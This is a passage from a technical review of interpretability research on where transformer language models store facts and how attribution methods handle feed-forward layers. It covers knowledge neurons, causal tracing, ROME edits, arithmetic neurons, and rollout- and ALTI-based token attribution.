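Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for high activation instead of a high score had almost no effect. But the 29% drop follows largely from how the neurons were chosen, since a high score already means that setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability.

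A test on sentences from the web is more independent. The neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out. Because the type of missing word also differs between the two groups, a neuron that promotes city names in general could produce the same gap. Some individual cases are more convincing. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital, but 1.27 on one that called it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland.

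Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the neurons' values. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each value and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, and in none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

### Restoring a fact to a corrupted run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run uses the same corrupted embeddings, but the researchers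 restore the clean run's vector at one position and layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information needed for the answer.

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. For these two figures, they restored several neighboring layers at once because a single layer's output has little effect on its own. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

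Recovering the answer doesn't show where it came from. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, so any vector that identifies the Space Needle should help, even if it contains nothing about Seattle. A second test by Meng and colleagues addresses part of this problem. They restored the clean residual stream at the last subject token but held the later feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer brought the answer back. Holding the attention outputs instead caused no such loss. So the middle feed-forward layers have to process the subject after the early layers identify it. The test is imperfect because the frozen outputs also add wrong information about the subject.

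Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that middle feed-forward layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add properties they have stored about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact with a rank-one edit

To test whether feed-forward layers store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to write false ones into a single middle layer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only W₂, the matrix that holds the values. ROME uses m, the vector of all the layer's memory coefficients, to look up a fact, whereas Geva and colleagues had examined one key at a time.

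The edit takes three steps. The first is to find m for the subject. The researchers run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different short random beginning, and average the coefficients at the last token. Next they use gradient descent to search for a vector t that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before. Finally they change the matrix so that m produces t. If W is W₂ transposed, so that the layer's output is Wm, the new matrix is

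Ŵ = W + (t − Wm)(C⁻¹m)ᵀ / (mᵀC⁻¹m).

C records which coefficients tend to be large together in ordinary text, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by m gives exactly t. For any other vector of coefficients n, the output moves by the same difference t − Wm, multiplied by

(mᵀC⁻¹n) / (mᵀC⁻¹m).

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, C is the identity matrix and m is (2, 0). The edit then leaves the output unchanged for a subject with coefficients (0, 3) and makes half of the change for one with coefficients (1, 1). With a realistic C, the formula gives the edit that disturbs the layer's other associations least, measured by squared error. The added matrix is one column times one row, so its rank is one. The edit moves many neurons' values by different amounts along one direction, rather than rewriting a single entry of the memory.

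Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts that they built for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. It should also succeed on paraphrases, and it should leave alone neighboring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other places in Seattle. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors left intact |
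|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The method of Dai and colleagues barely changed GPT-2 XL's answers, which is a reason to doubt that a few neurons control a fact in that model. ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best in layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effect.

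### Enrichment at the subject, extraction at the end

Causal tracing shows little about how the information at "Needle" reaches the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this path in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

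The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to other tokens across several neighboring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the tokens that express the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

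By then the subject's vector contains much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues projected this vector through the unembedding matrix, and in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, they measured what share of the top 50 tokens appears in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose to nearly 50% at the last subject token, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

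Feed-forward layers supply most of the related tokens. When the researchers set the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Because the prompt contains none of these related tokens, this is good evidence that early feed-forward layers add learned associations, a process the 2023 study calls subject enrichment. But the measure detects associated words rather than facts, because it doesn't record how a word relates to the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's list includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

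In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer produced the answer, meaning that its output at the last position had the answer as its top token. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31%. When attention produced the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads had raised it above many other candidates, not just copied it.

Some attention heads also hold associations. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, applying one head's weights to the embedding of a subject token was enough to put the answer among the top ten tokens. Geva and colleagues note that this contradicts the common belief that only feed-forward layers hold such information. On their account, feed-forward layers add many attributes associated with the Space Needle, and attention selects "Seattle" because the prompt is about location. If so, a fact depends on both kinds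 of layer and may not be stored in either one alone.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer.

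The tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain in most of the model. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods, and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance.

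They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. If an edit can override other layers, its success is poor evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

Changing the output offset b₂ in a model's last feed-forward layer could make the model answer "Paris" to every question, but this would not show that the offset had stored a previous answer such as "Seattle". ROME's results are more informative because its edits also change answers to paraphrased questions and leave answers about most neighboring subjects unchanged. Its success shows that the memory coefficients at the last subject token identify the subject, and that later layers use what the feed-forward layer adds there. However, the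 edits could work even if that layer had not supplied the old answer.

The other interventions have similar limits. Restoring a vector shows that it carries something needed to produce the answer, and zeroing a layer's output shows that the answer depends on that layer. Neither result shows whether the layer supplies "Seattle" itself or prepares the subject's vector for a later attention head that supplies it from its own weights.

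A stronger test of storage would be to move weights and check whether the facts move with them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* comes close to this with small transformers whose feed-forward layer stores a map from books to authors. Swapping in a layer with a different map raised the loss on words outside the facts by only about 3%, so the layer that stores the facts is nearly separate from the rest of these models. Ordinary pretrained models aren't built this way, and Hase and colleagues note that exchanging layers in such models does great damage.

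The algebra behind ROME isn't specific to feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to several matrices in Mamba, a language model without attention layers, because it treats any linear map as a possible associative memory. Even so, *MLPs are Hebbians* describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. That description is fair if storing a fact means being necessary for recalling it and able to hold a new one. The evidence that those weights hold the original association is less direct and comes mostly from the enrichment experiments.

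### The same tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early feed-forward layers had large effects, as in the earlier experiments. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention layers mattered more.

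Choe and colleagues found that restoring attention outputs in the Qwen-based models helped recover the answer, but holding the same outputs at their corrupted values hardly reduced the recovery. They concluded that the second test had failed to suppress attention. They then zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time, which again pointed to early attention. This last test counts subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions, so it doesn't measure whether the model still gives the right answer.

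Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in larger models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. The diffusion models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps and can attend to the whole sequence. In all four models, the main early effect came from feed-forward layers at the last subject token, in the early to middle part of the model. Qwen also had a secondary effect in early attention, as did Dream, which started from Qwen's weights. In both studies, early attention contributes to recall in Qwen models, but the results differ on whether it outweighs the feed-forward layers. Model size is one possible reason for the difference.

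Park and Jo also edited 500 facts at once with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by testing them. Edits with one-token answers worked well in both kinds of model. With longer answers, success fell much more sharply in the diffusion models, even though the edits were in the right place. The method had prepared each edit for an input with the whole answer masked, but a diffusion model fills in an answer gradually, so it also works from partly completed versions. Preparing the edits on those versions too restored much of the lost success, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a layer plays no part in recall.

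### Facts or word patterns

An edit to the right layer may still not change anything that deserves to be called knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. They traced BERT's choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") determiners to two neurons, one for each. The method identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both", but also of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one.

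The method therefore finds neurons for grammar as readily as neurons for facts, and in the same top layers. Suppressing the grammar neurons shifted BERT's probabilities but changed its choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carry over to related statements, as a change in knowledge should. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they changed the answer to who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still named a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits succeeded on the original prompt at least 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns",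 which are tied to particular words and do not amount to knowledge.

These failures are stronger evidence against calling the stored content "knowledge" than against the view that feed-forward layers are memories. A key-value memory works in one direction, so an entry that leads from Canada to Rome doesn't imply one from Rome to Canada. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits are directional and that changing both statements takes two edits. Edits fail to carry over to synonyms for a related reason. ROME ties the new answer to the coefficients at the end of "toothache", and those at the end of "tooth pain" may be quite different. CounterFact didn't reveal this because its paraphrases keep the subject's wording.

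The grammar result also fits Geva and colleagues' original 2020 claim, since many of the patterns they found in keys were about wording. But it undermines the idea that a special set of neurons stores facts. The synonym tests show that ROME gives the model a narrower association than its scores on paraphrases suggest.

### Routing in the last layer

Neurons could also influence a factual answer without supplying any part of it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that this happens in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Balogh identifies 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Seven fire on most ordinary text, each in response to a different linguistic property. On average, the layer's output raises the probability of the correct next token when four or fewer of these seven fire, and slightly lowers it when five or more do. The other 20 neurons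 push the prediction toward common function words, suppress wrong candidates or respond to boundaries in the text.

Balogh calls this arrangement routing, but the word may suggest too much control. When Balogh switches off the neuron that best indicates whether the other 20 are active, the model's predictions barely change.

To test the claims about knowledge neurons, Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' score to this layer on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to the group of 27, and many of the same neurons recurred whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas removing stored facts should have lowered it. In a further test, the combined contributions of the remaining neurons placed the right answer among their top ten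 tokens for only 18 of 160 factual prompts and none of the 15 about capitals.

The increase of 8 points is puzzling. By the formula at the start of this section, switching off one neuron with a positive score lowers the answer's probability. Switching off twenty such neurons together could raise it only if they interacted strongly. A simpler explanation would be that the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, which would include neurons that lower the answer's probability when active.

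Meng and colleagues, and Geva and colleagues in 2023, found enrichment at the subject's tokens in early and middle layers, not in the last layer. Attention then carries the result to later tokens. No attention layer follows the last feed-forward layer, so nothing that layer adds at "Needle" can reach the end of the prompt. Balogh accepts that middle layers promote correct answers and suggests that the last layer only adjusts a nearly finished prediction. Balogh's finding bears more directly on the work of Dai and colleagues, who identified neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, although Balogh leaves open whether it holds for BERT.

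### Arithmetic neurons

Arithmetic is a good test of whether feed-forward layers do more than recall. Memorizing every sum of two whole numbers up to a total of 999 would take about half a million entries. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 37 + 45, one neuron might promote numbers between 80 and 90, and another might promote numbers ending in 2. The correct answer, 82, is the only number that both promote.

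In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a calculation written as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in later layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another problem. They then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

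In Llama 3 8B, researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the activations of all other neurons in these later layers with averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to come close to the full model's performance on addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons badly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The most common types of neurons for addition responded to digit patterns in the result, its remainder after division, or the range it fell in.

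The models sometimes solved a problem in one format but not in another. When Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, they corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. This is strong evidence that the formats share neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons compute the result. A simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream of Llama 3 8B at layer 19, and the copied activations came from layer 16 upward, so many of them probably carried an answer that had already been computed. The interventions left attention and all earlier layers intact, and these have to bring the numbers to the final position.

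Each of these neurons still has the form of a memory entry, but combining the entries counts as computation because the same few hundred patterns can produce answers to many different problems. Someone searching the model for a neuron that stores 37 + 45 = 82 might find none, even though the model gives the right answer.

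## Why attribution that skips the feed-forward layer can name the wrong tokens

A feed-forward neuron responds to information that attention has gathered from the prompt's tokens, whether the neuron is recalling a stored fact or helping with a sum. A method that scores those tokens should therefore account for what the neuron adds. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed a series of attribution methods that start from attention, and most of them covered more of the transformer layer than earlier ones had. But several don't trace the feed-forward layer's output back to the tokens. Most of these ignore that output, while ALTI-Logit credits it to the layer itself.

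### Attention weights and rollout

The simplest attribution uses attention weights as scores, so if the last position gives "Tower" a weight of 0.6, "Tower" gets a score of 0.6. But after the first layer, the vector at "Tower" also contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed this problem in a six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured the effect on the prediction. Attention weights in the first layer matched these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but in later layers the correlation never exceeded 0.29.

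Their solution, attention rollout, follows the mixing from layer to layer. In each layer, it averages the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix W_att, and adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

A = 0.5 W_att + 0.5 I.

Row i of A gives the share of position i's new vector that comes from each position's old vector. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers traces these shares back to the input:

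Ã₁ = A₁, then Ãₗ = Aₗ Ãₗ₋₁.

Suppose "Tower" puts an attention weight of 0.8 on "Eiffel" and 0.2 on itself in each of two layers, while "Eiffel" attends only to itself. After the first layer, rollout attributes 40% of the vector at "Tower" to "Eiffel". In the second layer, "Tower" takes 40% of its new vector from "Eiffel" and 60% from its own previous vector, 40% of which came from "Eiffel". The total share attributed to "Eiffel" is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%.

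The formula treats attention as if it added up the vectors at other positions unchanged. It leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward layer, and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advised caution because the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

### From weights to vectors

Attention multiplies each vector by the value and output matrices before adding it, and this can make the vector longer or shorter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore scored each token by the length, or norm, of the vector that attention adds on its behalf. If αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the score is

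‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.

A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a score of 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more.

Earlier studies had found that BERT puts a lot of attention on the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors of these tokens tended to be shortest where their attention weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the separators contributed little. Analyses based on attention weights alone had identified the wrong tokens because they left out a single transformation.

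A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and normalization that follow attention in BERT. The residual connection is already a sum. For normalization, they computed the standard deviation of the whole vector and divided every token's contribution by that same number. They then compared the part of each output that comes from other positions with the part that comes from the position's own vector:

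mixing ratio = ‖from others‖ / (‖from others‖ + ‖from itself‖).

The average ratio on Wikipedia text depended heavily on how much of the block they included:

| What the analysis includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and rollout's fixed residual share | 48.6% | 47.9% |
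| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with residual vector and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention weights alone suggest that nearly everything at a position comes from other tokens, but less than a fifth does in the full attention block. Rollout, which weights attention and the residual connection equally, also overstates how much comes from other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward layer for future work.

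*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for models like BERT that also includes the second residual connection and normalization, around the feed-forward layer, and combines the layers by rollout. The paper's subtitle refers to the whole encoder layer, but Modarressi and colleagues omit the feed-forward layer because its activation function is nonlinear. The feed-forward layer's output still affects the standard deviation by which the second normalization divides, but this divisor is the same for every token's contribution to a given position, so it can't change how those contributions rank.

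Including more components in an attribution method does not always improve its scores. Modarressi and colleagues compared their scores with a gradient-based attribution on movie reviews. Adding the first normalization lowered the rank correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The two normalizations partly cancel each other in BERT, so including only one can be worse than including neither.

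ALTI, by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, returns to the attention block but measures contributions differently. A long vector may point away from the block's output, and a few unusually large entries can dominate its length. ALTI therefore measures how close each contribution is to the output. If yᵢ is the output at position i and Tᵢⱼ is the part that comes from position j, then the score is proportional to

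max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. For example, suppose that one token contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−2, 1), for an output of (3, 1). Their lengths are 5 and about 2.2. The output has a size of 4 by this measure, and its distances from the two contributions are 3 and 5. The first token therefore scores 1, and the second scores 0 because its contribution mostly opposes the output. ALTI scales each position's scores to sum to one and combines the layers as rollout does.

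### Feed-forward outputs that stay with the layer

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI score how much each token contributes to a final vector, regardless of what the model predicts from it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit for models that generate text. ALTI-Logit explains the logit of a particular next token. It starts from direct logit attribution, which splits the logit into separate terms for the embedding, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers.

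Each attention term splits into one part per position. The vector at each position is already a mixture of input tokens, so the method uses ALTI's shares to divide each part among those tokens. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a layer in which one position adds 10 points to a logit and another adds 4. If the word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, "upon" gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points.

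ALTI-Logit does not divide the feed-forward terms among the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes the logit as the sum of the token scores and one term per feed-forward layer, apart from offsets. In the earlier example, where attention supplied 4 of the 12 points for "Paris" and feed-forward layers 7, ALTI-Logit would divide the 4 points among the tokens and credit the 7 to the layers. The reader can at least see how much of the logit the token scores leave unexplained.

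But those 7 points may depend on particular tokens. Ferrando and colleagues also analyzed individual feed-forward neurons and found one that promotes singular nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", it favors "movie" over "movies". The neuron's response depends on the determiner, but ALTI-Logit attributes its effect to the layer and none of it to "this".

Like direct logit attribution, ALTI-Logit has separate terms only for feed-forward outputs at the position that makes the prediction. It counts whatever a feed-forward layer adds at "Tower" as part of attention's contribution, and divides it among the tokens using shares that ignore the feed-forward layer. This matters for facts because, in the experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, feed-forward layers added associations mainly at the subject. *ADAG* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary web text with Llama 3.1 8B.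 More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token's logit was at an earlier position.

### How a feed-forward layer changes the shares

One defense of these methods is that a feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so it can't move information from one position to another. If we added it to rollout as a further step, its matrix would be the identity, and multiplying by it would change nothing. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes the layer as a "token-wise local drift" that refines each token's vector independently, but also notes that attention has already influenced these vectors.

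This defense fails because a vector already contains contributions from many tokens by the time it reaches the feed-forward layer, and the layer can amplify some of them and suppress others. *ADAG* indicates how far back these contributions come from. It took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the texts that activated them most strongly, and traced the activations back to input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

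A layer with one neuron is enough to show how the shares can change. Suppose that token A has contributed (3, 0) to the vector at some position and token B has contributed (0, 1), so A leads 3 to 1. The neuron has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 8), and we leave out normalization to keep the arithmetic simple. The dot product of the whole vector (3, 1) with the key is 1. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the neuron adds (0, 8):

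| | From A | From B | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Feed-forward output | (0, 0) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| After the residual addition | (3, 0) | (0, 9) | (3, 9) |

Here the neuron's output can be credited to B, because the neuron would add nothing without B's contribution but would still add (0, 8) without A's. After the layer, A's contribution has length 3 and B's has length 9, although no information has moved between positions. An attribution that stops at attention still gives A 75% of the vector, when A's share by length is now 25%. If a later attention head copies this vector to the end of the prompt, rollout carries the wrong shares there too.

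A neuron can also reduce a token's share. With the key (1, 0) and the value (−0.9, 0), the coefficient is 3 and the output is (−2.7, 0). This leaves A with 0.3, so B leads with 1. The token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the OPT models work roughly this way. The detector for "weather" responds to that word and suppresses it in the residual stream, but an attention map cannot show the reduction.

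The lengths 3 and 1 alone would not have told us which token the neuron responds to. We also need the directions of the two contributions, which methods that use rollout discard by reducing each contribution to a single number. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, consider this loss of information the most serious weakness of the earlier methods, ahead of their neglect of the feed-forward layer. The two problems are connected, because even a perfect rule for the feed-forward layer would need the vectors as input.

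### Content that comes from the weights

Only one of the nine units that B holds at the end of the example came from B itself. The other eight came from the neuron's value, which is part of the model's weights. Crediting B with all nine is reasonable if we want to know which token made the difference, but not if we want to know where the content came from.

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" doesn't contain "Paris", so the model has to supply the answer from its weights. If the prompt had mentioned Paris earlier, an attention head could have copied the answer from there. A correct token attribution might give "Eiffel" a high score in the original prompt, but the score wouldn't show whether "Eiffel" contained the answer or caused the model to retrieve it.

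An attribution that skips the feed-forward layer may thus weight the tokens wrongly and hide that some of the content came from the model's weights, not from any token. Dividing the layer's output among tokens more accurately could correct the weighting, but it still wouldn't show where that content came from, because a list of token scores has no entry for the model's weights. ALTI-Logit does have such entries, but only for layers at the final position, and they don't show which tokens activated the neurons.

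Offsets such as b₂ are the clearest case of content that belongs to no token. In their 2023 study of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues write the output of a whole layer as one vector per token plus a separate remainder for such terms. Modarressi and colleagues consider two alternatives in DecompX. One is to drop the offsets, but then the contributions no longer add up to the model's actual vector. The other is to divide each offset b among the tokens. If zₖ is the contribution of token k, that token's share of the offset is

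|b·zₖ| / Σⱼ |b·zⱼ|.

If A contributes (3, 0) and B contributes (0, 1), A gets three quarters of an offset of (1, 1) and B gets one quarter. The scores now add up, but part of each score comes from a vector that the layer would have added to any other prompt.

### Why researchers left the layer out

Attention and normalization are easy to divide among tokens because these methods hold some quantities fixed. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants for the given prompt. What remains is linear, so the operation can process each token's contribution separately and add up the results. The activation function g of a feed-forward layer doesn't allow this, because in general

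g(a + b) ≠ g(a) + g(b).

If one token contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron's activation is ReLU(1) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Kobayashi and colleagues note in their 2023 study that measuring the lengths of such separate results would not be mathematically valid, and that earlier norm-based analyses excluded the feed-forward layer for this reason. According to Arras and colleagues, early transformer versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backward through the network, also skipped these layers.

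Part of the difficulty is deciding how to divide credit fairly between tokens. Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where "Eiffel" contributes a = 1 and "Tower" contributes b = 1. The activation is 1 when both words are present and 0 when either is missing, so we could credit each word with 1, but then the scores would add up to 2. Giving each word half is a sensible convention, but we can't infer that split from the network.

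The layer could reweight tokens even without its activation function. In the example with A and B, a matrix that multiplied the second entry by 9 would have changed the shares in the same way. The value matrices in attention also stretch some directions more than others, which is why measuring vectors instead of weights moved credit away from BERT's separator tokens. The activation function makes the amount of stretching depend on everything at that position, so one token's share can depend on which other tokens are present.

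Attention is also nonlinear in the tokens, because a softmax produces its weights. A token can affect the output by changing how much attention other tokens receive, and methods that fix the weights ignore this effect. Nonlinearity alone doesn't justify leaving out the feed-forward layer, because a method can also simplify that layer's activation function for a given prompt, as later methods do.

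Some researchers avoid dividing the activation function among tokens by hand. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in an attention layer and measures how much the output of the whole block changes. The block includes the feed-forward layer, so that layer's response counts toward the token's score. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a BERT layer in two steps, one for attention and one for everything after it, then checks whether the combined scores agree with scores for the whole layer.

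### The case for leaving it out

One argument for ignoring feed-forward layers is that the residual connection may carry most of the vector past them. In the 2023 study, Kobayashi and colleagues found that in most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector bypassing the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the layer's output. They also found that the surrounding residual connections and normalization undo part of the layer's effect on each token's share. If the remaining effect is small, an attention map could be a reasonable approximation.

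Comparing lengths doesn't show that attribution can safely ignore the feed-forward layer. Suppose token A contributes (10, 0), token B contributes (0, 8), and B activates a neuron that adds (0, 4). The vector that bypasses the layer, (10, 8), is more than three times as long as the neuron's output, but the neuron raises B's contribution from 8 to 12, above A's 10. The same argument would justify ignoring attention, since Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2021 that less than a fifth of the attention block's output comes from other positions. A small addition can change the ranking when the leading tokens are close, or when it points in the direction that determines the prediction.

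A method can also find the right tokens without tracing feed-forward outputs. When Arras and colleagues tested whether attributions pick out the subject that determines a verb's form, ALTI-Logit did better on GPT-2 than the methods that trace through feed-forward layers, though not on Llama 3. In this task, attention has to bring information about the subject to the position before the verb, so a method that follows attention has a good chance of finding the subject. The result is weaker evidence about predictions such as "Paris", where the content comes from the weights.

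Another defense of leaving out the feed-forward layer is that an attention map should show only the routes information can take. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout on an image transformer for this reason. It describes attention matrices as part of the model's "native information-routing pathway" and notes that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. The omission is legitimate for this purpose because the feed-forward layer creates no new routes between positions.

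However, the same paper describes rollout as an estimate of how much each part of the image contributes to the final vector. That is a stronger claim, because a route with a small weight can carry information that a later neuron amplifies, as B's contribution shows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report an attribution's assumptions along with its scores. One of rollout's assumptions is that every feed-forward layer leaves each token's share of the vector unchanged.

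## Measured effect of feed-forward blocks on token contributions

Kobayashi and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2023 study. They computed one attention map just before each feed-forward layer and another just after it, then measured how much the layer rearranged the tokens' contributions. For the second map, they used integrated gradients to divide the nonlinear layer's output among tokens.

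### Splitting a neuron's activation among tokens

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to explain a whole network. For a function F with input x and baseline x′, input i gets the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

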